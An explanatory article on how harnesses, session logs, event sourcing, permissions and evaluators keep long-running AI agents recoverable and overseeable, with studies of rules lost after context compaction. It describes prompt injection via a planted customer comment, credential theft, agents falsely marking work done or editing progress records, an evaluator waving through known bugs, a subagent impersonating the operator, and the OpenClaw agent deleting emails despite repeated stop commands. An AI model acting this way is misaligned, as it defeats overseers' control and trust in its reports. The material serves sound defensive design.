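# External persistence and oversight structures for long-running autonomous agents

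## What a long-running agent needs besides its task

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Agents write software, answer support requests and administer servers, and some now work for hours or days on a single assignment. External persistence and oversight structures are the parts of the system outside the model that keep a long run going and under control. They include files and logs that hold the state of the work, saved copies to return to after a failure, permissions that limit what the agent can access, and monitors (people, programs or other models) that can raise an alarm or stop the run.

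Suppose a company wants to move its customer database of 340 tables from an old server to a new one. On Monday morning an engineer tells an agent to copy every table, check that the copies match, and switch the company's website over on Wednesday night. The engineer also tells the agent to ask before deleting anything on the old server. This is a standing rule, an instruction meant to bind the agent for the whole run. These instructions describe the task clearly enough, but they leave out most of what the agent will need by Tuesday.

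### The loop and the context window

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop step by step. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any stored memories and the user's request. The model returns text. If the text contains a request for a tool, such as a database command that copies the customer table, the harness runs the command, so the model never accesses the database directly. The harness then adds the output to a list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

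The model also remembers nothing from one call to the next. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) explains that the code that calls the model stores the conversation and sends it again every time. The model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In March 2026 Waites put the usual window at 200,000 tokens and the largest at perhaps a million, and estimated that an academic paper takes up about 10,000. If each table in the migration produces 15,000 tokens of definitions, commands, error messages and checks, the whole job produces 5.1 million tokens, and even a million-token window fills up after 66 tables, some time on Monday.

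A larger window would postpone the problem, but the model would recall each token less accurately as the window filled. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this "context rot". These models use the transformer architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and the model captures those relationships less well as *n* grows. The decline in recall is gradual and starts well before the window is full.

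So the harness has to shorten the agent's history, usually by compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarises its own history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The model must choose what to keep before anyone knows what the later work will require. Compaction can even remove a standing rule, as happened to an email agent whose owner had told it not to delete emails.

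Anything that must outlast the context window therefore has to be stored outside it. The most complete record is a session log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines the session as an append-only log of everything that happened in a run, which means that software can add entries but cannot change or remove them. The context window holds only what the model reads on one call, but the harness can fetch part of the log whenever the model needs earlier entries.

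### How long agents work unattended

Runs as long as the migration already exist. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) cites more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in Anthropic's internal tests in autumn 2025, and a Google service built for agents that run for days at a time. It is harder to establish how long agents usually go without help, because the best-known figures measure task difficulty instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon", which is the length of task, timed on human experts, that a model can complete with a given reliability, often 50%. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by METR's November 2026 update, frontier models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures difficulty, and that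 agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour work on this scale. Much of the database migration is similar work, fairly easy but long enough to overflow the window.

OpenAI's internal figures come closer to daily practice. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, though, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from 13% to 35%. Some of that gain may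 come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Total runtime reached 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but this figure sums the runtimes of agents working in parallel.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a harsher conclusion from the same OpenAI data. At 80% reliability, Naam's extrapolation from benchmarks gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about twelve minutes for real research work. The two numbers are less contradictory than they look, because benchmark tasks are self-contained and have clear tests of success, which is often not true of a researcher's requests. This suggests that the agent can probably do the migration but will probably need somebody at some point during the three days.

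### Four needs

The agent first needs to remember what was done. By Tuesday morning it is in its second context window, and it has to know which tables it has finished, that the old server stores dates in local time, and that the engineer agreed on Monday to leave out one obsolete table. Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The common solution is a file of notes that the agent updates as it works and rereads after each reset.

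At 2 a.m. on Wednesday, the machine running the harness fails halfway through copying table 212. If the session log is on another machine, a new harness can read it and resume from the last event, which is how Anthropic's Managed Agents recover. That isn't enough here, because the last entry may be the copy command with no result after it, and the log doesn't show how much of the command the database carried out. Running it again might duplicate half the table, and skipping it might lose the other half. The company needs either a checkpoint of the new database, which is a saved state it can go back to, or a copying procedure that is safe to run twice. Osmani advises saving state after a set number of units of work, since saving only at the end protects nothing and saving at every step is too much.

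A long-running agent also needs to leave evidence for other people. On Friday a customer reports six missing invoices, and the engineer has to find out whether the agent lost them or they were missing all along. The run is over and a new agent has no memory of it, so the engineer has to rely on stored commands and results. Osmani's test is whether a team can reconstruct the last 24 hours from durable storage. A team that can't, in his words, has "a long-running shell script that happens to call an LLM". Even when a team can, somebody still has to read 24 hours of activity, which Osmani lists among the unsolved problems.

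The fourth need is for someone to watch the run while there is still time to act, and to be able to stop it. If the engineer kills the process in the middle of Wednesday's switchover, the website may point at a half-filled database, so the work needs places where it can safely pause. The stop also has to work without the agent's cooperation. Some platforms let an agent pause with its full state intact, for hours if necessary, until a person approves the next action.

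### Notes for the agent, evidence for its overseers

Two of these needs seem to call for the same thing, a file that says what happened. It is tempting to keep just one.

An agent's notes should be short, because every line takes up room in its context window, and the agent should be free to rewrite them. For example, when it discovers on Tuesday that the dates are in local time, it should delete Monday's wrong guess so that it doesn't rely on that guess in a later window. But the overseers still need a record of the wrong guess, because it explains why the first forty tables have shifted timestamps.

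Suppose the company keeps a single progress file for both the agent and the engineer. If the agent can edit the file, it may tidy "table 87: 312 rows short, retried" into "table 87: done", and on Friday the engineer will find no record of the shortfall. If the file is complete and append-only, it grows to millions of tokens and keeps each superseded guess beside its correction. A short append-only file is no better, because the agent keeps rereading its old errors and the engineer sees only what the agent thought worth writing down.

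Who writes the file matters as much as who can change it. An agent's notes contain what the model concluded, whereas a log written by the harness contains the commands that ran and their output. Waites saw this difference while testing a compaction program. He had set the threshold to zero so that a single message triggered compaction, and the logs showed that the summariser had reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. When he asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it said no. It correctly described the summary in its context window, but confidently and wrongly explained that the system had supplied it as a briefing at the start of the conversation. After Waites gave the agent a count of compactions, the same model with the same prompts answered correctly.

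This is one informal trial, and nothing in it suggests deceit. The agent had no access to the moment when its history changed, and a number recorded by other software corrected its mistake. The trial shows that an agent can be wrong about its own run without any motive to mislead. The migration agent should therefore have its notes, and the harness should write a separate log that the agent can read but not alter. To keep an administrator from altering the log unnoticed, designers use hash chains, which link entries so that later changes show.

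### Crashes, mistakes, attackers and false reports

A safeguard against one kind of problem may not help with another. Crashes are the easiest to plan for, because nobody is trying to corrupt the record and a log on a separate machine will usually survive. But if the agent makes an honest mistake, such as confusing the two servers' addresses and emptying a table on the old one, the log will record the deletion accurately but can't be used to restore the rows. A backup that the same mistake can't reach could restore them, or a permission that blocks the command could prevent the loss.

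Outside attackers reach the agent through the material it reads. One of the 340 tables holds customer comments, and a comment might say that the agent must send the server's password to a certain address to complete the migration. This is prompt injection, and it can work because the comment enters the same context window as the engineer's instructions. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs in the user's own environment, had accumulated more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities since November 2025, five of them critical. Persistence can make an injection worse, because if the agent copies the planted sentence into its notes, the sentence will still be there after every reset.

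The remaining cause is an agent that misreports its work. Mostly this seems to happen because agents judge their own work too generously. Osmani notes that models asked whether they are done say yes more often than they should. An agent might also misreport knowingly, to pass a check or hide a forbidden step. The engineer may be unable to tell which has happened, but much of the design is the same either way. A separate program can count the rows on both servers, and the harness can store the results where the agent has no write access. Intent matters more for monitoring, because an agent that is hiding something may also behave differently when it detects monitoring.

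### Rules in the prompt and limits in the permissions

The engineer's rule about deletion is a sentence in the prompt. The model reads it along with everything else in the context window and usually follows it. Pirch and colleagues describe such agents' instruction files as "generic instructions and suggestions as opposed to direct enforcement mechanisms", and point out that later text can override any security guidance in them. Compaction can also remove the rule from the context window.

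The company could instead give the agent a database account that can only read from the old server. A delete command would then fail regardless of the model's context or reasoning. Pirch and colleagues compare this with an operating system, where the kernel, the privileged core, grants or refuses programs access to files. In their analogy, the model is the untrusted user and the harness is the kernel. But in all four agents they studied, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who subverted the text-processing code was well placed to get past the access controls.

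In an early design of Anthropic's Managed Agents, code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, the passwords and tokens that give access to other systems. An attacker could steal them by planting an instruction (a prompt injection) that got the model to read its own environment. Anthropic considered issuing tokens with narrower permissions, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. Instead, it moved the credentials to a vault outside the sandbox, the restricted environment where the model's code runs, and a separate program now uses them on the agent's behalf. A successful injection can still make the agent misuse its tools, but it can no longer steal the credentials.

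Permissions can't prevent every mistake, however. The migration agent needs write access to the new server, so it can fill that server with wrong data without exceeding any limit, and no database permission can express "hold off the switchover if the totals look odd". Judgements like that have to stay in the prompt or go to a person. Deletion is easier to control, because the harness can detect most delete commands before running them and hold each one until the engineer approves it. The database account's permissions can block any that the harness misses.

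## Anthropic's coding agents, from progress files to an external session log

An agent copying 340 tables in the right order over three days needs a way to stay on course, as well as permissions that limit the damage it can do. Anthropic published its first method for keeping such a run on course in November 2025, in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*. Each session of the agent wrote ordinary files for the next session to use. Anthropic's engineers had found that Opus 4.5, then a frontier coding model, could not build a production-quality web application from a prompt like "build a clone of claude.ai", even when the harness ran it in a loop across many context windows and compacted its history along the way.

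### Progress files and feature lists

The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, it would find half-written code with no notes, guess at what had happened, and spend much of its time getting the basic application to run again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summary did not always include clear instructions for the next session. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application already worked and declare the job done.

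Agents also marked features as complete without testing them as a user would, according to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, an independent summary of Anthropic's post of the same title. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, Anthropic engineers Prabaker and Wilson (2026) give the example of a button that looks finished but has no backend.

Anthropic's remedy gives the first session a different prompt from all the others. This session, the "initializer agent", builds no features. It writes a setup script that starts the application, a progress file in which each session will note what it did, and a list of everything the finished application must do. It then makes a first commit in git, the version-control system that stores successive snapshots of a project's files. For the claude.ai clone the list ran to more than 200 features, and the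 initializer marked every one as failing. An entry for the database migration might look like this:

```json
{
  "category": "data",
  "description": "The invoices table matches on both servers",
  "steps": [
    "Count the rows on the old and the new server",
    "Compare the sum of all invoice amounts",
    "Open the ten latest invoices on the test website"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Prabaker and Wilson list what each later session does:

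1. It finds its working directory and reads the progress file.
2. It runs the setup script and a quick test, to make sure that the application still works before anything changes.
3. It picks exactly one feature that doesn't pass yet.
4. It builds the feature and tries it in a browser through Puppeteer, a tool that lets a program click and type on a web page.
5. If the check succeeds, it commits the code and marks the feature as passing.

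The next session then starts with an empty context window. A session that runs out of context can now leave at most one feature half-built, and an agent that might otherwise declare the project finished too early has a file in front of it with 150 entries still marked "false". The browser test is limited because Puppeteer can't easily show the agent some of the browser's own elements, such as alert boxes.

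Anthropic's engineers chose JSON, a format of named fields and values, because their models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown file, which is lightly formatted text. The likely reason is that models tend to reword prose, whereas a session that finishes a JSON entry has to change only one word. Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude 4 models recommends free text for the progress notes.

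Prabaker and Wilson point out, though, that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. The same agent writes the code, runs the test and changes the flag, so the migration agent could mark table 87 as passing without counting a single row. Git commits preserve earlier versions of the list, but an agent with full use of git can rewrite that history too. Wilson also said that the initializer could write out hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out design decisions that were wrong from the start.

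### A separate evaluator

A list of checks is of limited use if the agent running them is too easily satisfied. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026), who works at Anthropic, found that agents grading their own work praised it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Rajasekaran therefore gave the grading to a second agent, the evaluator. It is also a language model and tends to be generous towards a model's output, but making a separate evaluator sceptical proved much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

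The full harness had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It left out technical detail, because a wrong decision at that stage would affect everything built later. A generator then wrote the software in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running application in a browser and graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If a sprint scored below the minimum on any criterion, it failed and went back to the generator with detailed feedback.

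Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator negotiated a contract that defined "done". The generator proposed what to build and how to verify it, the evaluator objected to weak tests or missing cases, and they exchanged files until they agreed. The contract for one sprint, on a level editor for video games, had 27 criteria. Prabaker and Wilson add that their team tried showing the evaluator the generator's reasoning, but went back to a structured handoff because the evaluator could pick up the generator's mistaken confidence.

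To see what the extra agents achieved, Rajasekaran asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, once alone and once in the full harness. The single agent took about 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200, according to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a commentary on the experiment. Anthropic's own accounts fit these figures. Prabaker and Wilson also give about six hours and $200 for the harness, and Rajasekaran says it cost over 20 times as much as the single agent.

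The single agent's program looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to any key, because the code connecting them to the game was broken. In the harness's version, the character moved, but it overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it and then got stuck behind a wall.

The difference is striking, but it comes from one request with one run on each side, and Rajasekaran judged the results. The two runs also weren't building the same product, because the planner had expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints. Rajasekaran reports no solo run with a $200 budget. That money would have paid for about 22 solo attempts, or for one long solo run with an instruction to play the game before finishing, and either might have produced a working game.

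The individual bugs the evaluator found are better evidence of its value than the overall comparison. It found one, an error in the order of the web server's routes, by using the program. According to Prabaker, the error passed the unit tests but could have broken the application in production. In early runs, though, Rajasekaran watched the evaluator identify real problems, reason that they weren't serious, and approve the sprint anyway. Over several rounds, he read its logs, found where its judgement differed from his, and changed its prompt.

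Much of this machinery would be excessive for the migration. A short program can compare row counts with less compute than a model, which might also wrongly dismiss a mismatch. An evaluator is more useful where no exact test exists, such as when judging whether the website still makes sense to a customer after the switchover.

### Moving the session out of the container

Progress files and contracts are stored in the agent's working environment and disappear if that environment does. Anthropic had this problem with the first version of Managed Agents, its hosted service for long runs, which kept the session, the harness and the sandbox in one container, an isolated environment on a server with its own files and programs. When a container failed, the session was lost. When one hung, engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a harness bug, a lost network packet and a dead container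 all looked the same. To find the cause, they had to open a command line inside the container, but it often held customer data, so in practice they could hardly debug it.

The redesign separates the three parts, which now communicate through a handful of calls.

| Call | Effect |
|---|---|
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | The harness adds an entry to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | A new harness takes over an existing session |
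| `getSession(id)` | The new harness retrieves the session's log |
| `getEvents()` | The harness fetches a chosen stretch of the log |
| `execute(name, input)` | The harness runs a tool or a command in a sandbox and receives text back |
| `provision({resources})` | A standard recipe creates a fresh sandbox |

In the earlier example, the harness's machine fails at 2 a.m. on Wednesday, halfway through table 212. By then the harness has used `emitEvent` to record the model's request for the copy command and `execute` to send the command off. Recovery needs nothing from the failed machine. A new harness starts elsewhere with `wake`, calls `getSession`, and assembles the model's input from the log. The last event in the log is the request for the copy command, with no result recorded.

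Anthropic says the new harness resumes "from the last event" but doesn't explain how it handles a command that was still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires the harness to tell the model explicitly what is uncertain after a crash. The migration agent could then count the rows in the new table 212, find only half of them, empty the table and start the copy again. In *L3M* (2026), another log-based design, the runtime records each action before starting it, so after a crash every action that ran has a record, though a recorded action may never have run.

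A failed sandbox is simpler to handle. The harness receives an error instead of the command's output and passes it to the model. If the model retries, `provision` creates a new container. The recipe presumably restores only what it lists, such as a fresh copy of the code repository. Any files the agent had written in the old container but not saved elsewhere would be lost, so it is still worth committing after each feature.

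Anthropic published figures on speed but not on how often sessions survive a crash. In the old design, every session had to wait for its container, copy the repository and start its processes before the model could produce anything, even if it never used the sandbox. Now the model can start as soon as the harness has read the log, and a container starts only when the model needs one. The median wait for the first token fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%. A customer waiting at a keyboard will notice the faster start, but it makes little difference to a job that lasts three days.

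Recovery also still depends on Anthropic. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), which proposes a rival design, objects that the recovery system is inside one operator's infrastructure and can fail along with it. If the whole service goes down on Wednesday night, the company doing the migration can't read the log until the service returns.

The credentials vault relies on the same separation. For custom tools, the program that uses the vault receives a token that identifies the session, and even the harness never handles the real credentials. For git, however, the platform uses the repository's access token while it sets up the sandbox and connects the token to the local copy, so the agent can push and pull without handling it. Anthropic doesn't explain how this keeps the token from other code in the same sandbox. In an ordinary git setup with the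 token in the repository's address, such code could read it.

### The stored log and the model's view of it

An external session log doesn't also have to serve as the model's input. Compaction also does less harm when it drops something a later step needs, because the harness can retrieve it from the log. Suppose Monday night's summary omits the error messages from table 40, and on Tuesday the agent finds shifted timestamps in table 160. The harness can call `getEvents` for the events just before table 40 finished and put the original messages back in the model's context.

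The harness may also rearrange or shorten events before the model reads them. One reason is to keep the beginning of the prompt the same, which lowers cost because the provider can reuse earlier computation. Anthropic's engineers left all such decisions to the harness because, they said, they couldn't predict what future models would need. The session therefore guarantees only that events are durable and retrievable.

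`getEvents` selects events by position, which works well when the agent knows roughly where to look. *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes Scroll, a system that adds keyword search. The model writes Python code that searches and filters the log, and only the result enters its context window. The code can read the log but can't change it. By searching for "timezone", the migration agent could find a warning from Monday without knowing it was event 2,417.

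### Rebuilding state from events

Managed Agents uses its log mainly to resume a conversation. A stricter approach, event sourcing, treats the log as the only authoritative record and computes everything else from it. Banks work in a similar way: an account balance is the sum of the deposits and withdrawals, and anyone who doubts the balance can add them up again. If *s*₀ is the starting state, *e*ₙ the *n*th event and *f* a fixed rule for applying events, then

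*s*ₙ = *f*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

and a program can recover the state at any moment by starting from *s*₀ and replaying the events up to that point. For table 87 the events might be "copied", "312 rows short", "copied again" and "counts match". After the fourth event the computed progress file says "done", and the agent can read that short version. On Friday the engineer can replay the log only as far as the second event and see the shortfall. The agent and the engineer each get the file they need, and neither file can drift away from the record, because software generates both.

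Workflow systems such as Temporal used this method before language-model agents existed. It requires *f* to give the same result every time, which a language model usually won't do. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) solves this by storing model and tool replies along with the other events, so that a replay reads the stored replies and makes no new calls.

#### ESAA

Event sourcing does little for an overseer if the agent can write whatever it likes into the log. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes an architecture for software projects in which the agent has no write access to the project or the log. The agent can only submit a structured message that proposes file changes or reports a problem. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, checks the message against a schema and rules on what each type of task may change. If the message breaks a rule, the orchestrator records a rejection. Otherwise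 it makes the change, adds the event to the log and recalculates the project's task list.

ESAA also includes a check that replays the log, puts the resulting task list into a standard form with sorted fields and no stray spaces, and computes its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. It then compares this hash with the one that the orchestrator stored when it last calculated the list. If someone has since changed a task's status in the log, the hashes won't match. But the published pseudocode never hashes the stored list itself, so the check would still pass if an agent changed "todo" to "done" there. It would also pass if someone changed the log and then recalculated the list, and catching that requires links between the log entries. The published schema also accepts proposed changes to any path that begins with `.roadmap/`, the folder that holds the log, so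 only the additional rules can block a proposal to change the log.

ESAA is also vulnerable to crashes. It is supposed to record an event before any irreversible effect, but dos Santos Filho's list of the orchestrator's steps puts the file changes before the log entry. If the orchestrator failed between the two, the project would contain an unrecorded change, which L3M's ordering prevents.

The two case studies were a landing page with 9 tasks and 49 events, and a clinical dashboard with 50 tasks and 86 events. On the dashboard, four agents based on different models worked in parallel for about 15 hours, and once recorded six entries within a minute without disturbing the order of the log. Only 31 of the 50 tasks were complete at the time of the analysis, though the paper's abstract describes both projects as successful. The orchestrator rejected nothing in either study. Dos Santos Filho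 takes this as a sign that the format kept the agents within the rules. That may be right, but without any rejections, neither study tested whether the orchestrator would stop an agent that broke the rules.

The dashboard's log also contains less than the design calls for. It records when agents claim and complete tasks but not when they write files, though dos Santos Filho says readers can infer the file writes from the other entries. Replaying such a log can rebuild the task list but not the code. In a printed extract, Claude Opus 4.6 claims a documentation task and completes it 26 seconds later, with the result "Rules documented: true". The log records the time and the agent's name, but an evaluator would have to judge whether the document was any good. ESAA checks the form and place of a change, while LogAct, a design from Meta, handles approval of the action itself.

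#### Springdrift

ESAA's longest run lasted less than a day. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that one operator used by web chat and email over 23 days, 19 of them working days. The agent kept its memory in ten append-only files, including facts, tasks and messages, and rebuilt its current state by replaying them. A background process committed the whole directory to git every five minutes, so the operator could return the agent to an earlier point or compare its memory on two dates. Supervising processes restarted any part that crashed. Over the 23 days, they handled 714 timeouts in language model calls and several crashes without human intervention.

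The files grew to 41.3 megabytes. For each new cycle of work, the harness selected at most 8,000 characters of background from them by default, cutting the least important parts if there was too much. Springdrift also halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days, but it calculates this when it reads the fact and leaves the stored value unchanged. If the agent was 80% confident in January that a client preferred morning meetings, it would treat this as 40% after a month and 20% after two, while the file would still list 80%.

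Brady also kept two records of each cycle. A language model wrote a narrative of what happened, and the runtime separately logged every model call, tool call and safety decision, 24,035 entries in all. From these logs, Brady reconstructed one 56-second cycle with six model calls and five tool calls, without access to the running system. The paper is inconsistent about the date of this episode, giving 15 March in one place and 28 March in another.

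A more serious problem was found on 21 March. A tool that let a subordinate agent ask the operator a question was sending its text into the main agent's input as if the operator had typed it, so the subordinate agent could in effect impersonate the operator. The log hadn't revealed this because it recorded the messages as normal user input. An append-only log keeps whatever label an entry was given, so the software has to establish who sent a message before it writes the entry. The main agent noticed the odd conversations and traced the cause, and Brady replaced the tool.

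Brady acknowledges that the evidence comes from one agent and one operator, that no test removed any component, and that the reported successes were picked as illustrations. Git history in the same directory protects against mistakes better than against loss, since Springdrift sends copies to another machine only if the operator turns that on.

### What stronger models make unnecessary

If agents need progress files and evaluators because today's models forget things and stop early, better models could soon make all this engineering unnecessary. Anthropic has supplied the best-known evidence for this view.

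Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, which Anthropic's engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, because the same session carried on with a shorter history. The engineers therefore added context resets, in which the harness clears the window entirely and starts a fresh agent with a structured handoff. This worked, but it used more tokens and added delay and complexity. When Anthropic ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the model no longer finished early and the resets had become "dead weight". Prabaker and Wilson's talk places the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has published no rates of early finishing for either pair of models. The finding is credible as an account of what engineers noticed in their own runs.

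Rajasekaran then tried removing other parts of the harness. He first cut it back radically, but he couldn't match the earlier results or tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so he removed one part at a time instead. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and with the new model the sprints were unnecessary, as the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. The planner stayed, because without it the generator built a smaller application. The evaluator moved to the end of the build and became optional for tasks that the model could do reliably alone. On a harder task, a music production program that took about four hours and $124, the evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. In July 2026 Anthropic also removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models, as it reported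 in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers a hypothesis to explain this. Developers now train models inside coding harnesses, where the models may learn to search for the next step, recover from errors and judge when to stop, which specialised harnesses used to handle. A stronger model in a plain harness then tends to catch up with a weaker model in an elaborate one.

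Some models still have the old problems. When *AutoLab* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, in a simple code-editing harness, they tended to submit their work too early, and *AutoLab* had to add a prompt to discourage this. In 12-hour runs with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, *EdgeBench* (2026) found that a harness that kept an explicit goal active often did better than one that only kept the session going. Training a model in one harness can also make it less able to work in others. The software developer Armin Ronacher observed in July 2026 that newer Claude models may have adapted so strongly to Claude Code's editing tool that they handle other editing tools worse, whereas Opus 4.5 had adapted to them very well.

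*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes harness components that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, from those that manage context or separate roles. It predicts that the first kind will become unnecessary, but finds no clear reason why the need for the second should depend on the model's strength. A task longer than the context window will need some harness in any case. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) goes further, arguing that on long tasks, tracking state and verifying results let strong models finish work they could not complete alone.

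*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) measured how removing parts of a harness affected the scores of small models. With a 9-billion-parameter model, removing the ledger, a running record of the work, together with the controls that relied on it, lowered the score on unseen tasks by 0.145. Removing the hard blocks on certain actions made no measurable difference to the score on the development tasks. A block can still be worth keeping when it doesn't measurably raise the score. If it prevents one catastrophic deletion, such as the loss of a company's database, in every thousand runs, it raises the average success rate by only about 0.001, which is far too little for such a test to detect.

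The "dead weight" finding therefore applies to a part whose only purpose was to correct a habit of the model, not to the session log or the credentials vault. Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early, but the server running its harness could still fail at 2 a.m., and a stolen access token would have been just as useful to a thief. The engineer still needs evidence on Friday, and may need more of it, because an agent that works for two hours without a break produces two hours of actions that nobody has watched.

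Removing one part of a harness can also shift work onto another. With resets, each new session began from a designed, structured handoff. Without them, Rajasekaran's agents ran in one continuous session and relied on automatic compaction to keep the history short. Prabaker and Wilson warn that compaction summaries still lose information and can drift, even with newer models. Their harness regularly puts the original specification back into the builder's and the evaluator's context, so it doesn't depend on the summary. An instruction the user gave only in conversation, such as "ask before deleting", still does.

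## How an email agent lost the rule against deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an agent a standing rule in a chat message. She was trying out OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Pirch and colleagues examined, for sorting email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, and she had come to trust it with small tasks.

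### The inbox cleanup

Yue then gave the agent her real inbox and asked it to check this one too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This inbox was much larger than the test one, and working through it triggered compaction. The agent then began deleting emails. Her screenshot shows commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list, with a comment about looping "until we clear everything old". Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced her posts about the incident on his blog on 23 February.

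Yue was following this on her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and stopped it there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* mentions only an attempt to delete them.

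Yue's own explanation is that compaction removed the instruction. This is plausible, but confirming it would require the summary that the agent was working from. Another user suggested that OpenClaw's instruction files might have told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply that she had deleted every such line she could find, might have missed one, and hadn't figured that part out yet. A lost rule would explain why the agent didn't wait for approval, but not, by itself, why a request for suggestions turned into mass deletion.

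### How a summary keeps the task and drops the rule

A harness often starts compaction when the agent's history fills 90 to 95% of the context window. The new context usually holds only the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions), the model's summary and a request to continue.

When the migration agent reaches that limit after 66 tables, the model might write this summary:

```text
Goal: move 340 tables to the new server; switch the website over Wednesday night.
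Done: tables 1-66 copied and checked.
Problem: the old server's disk is 97% full and exports are failing.
Next: free up space on the old server, then export table 67.
```

Every line is accurate, and an agent could resume the copying from here. But the engineer's rule about deletion hasn't come up since Monday morning, because the agent has had no reason to delete anything, so the model leaves it out. The last line now reads like an order to delete files, and the agent no longer has any instruction to ask first.

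*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is also a new text in a different voice. The rewording can change what seems settled and how much care seems necessary. "Suggest what you would delete" may become "delete promotional email", which would explain the part that puzzled Yue.

A later compaction won't bring the rule back, because the model writes each new summary from the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a compaction discards no longer reaches the model. A recoverable session log would still contain the rule, but the agent has little reason to search for something its context no longer mentions. Pi, the agent toolkit inside OpenClaw, opens the new context with a one-sentence notice that a summary has replaced the earlier history. Claude Code also includes a warning that the summary may be out of date and the location of the full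 transcript.

### What agents do once the rule is gone

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-enacts Yue's request with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and had the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the agent's history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness used Pi's summary prompt to compact it. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", which did not approve any deletion.

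The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37%). In one of the 28, the summary changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. The 100 sessions came from 20 random starts, each continued with five different messages, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent trials.

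Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested other rules with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. In each of its nine scripted tasks, the agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then works through a series of harmless requests, and finally receives a request for what the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's last tool call, for example the recipient's address, so no model has to judge whether the agent broke the rule. Chen ran each task three times with seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

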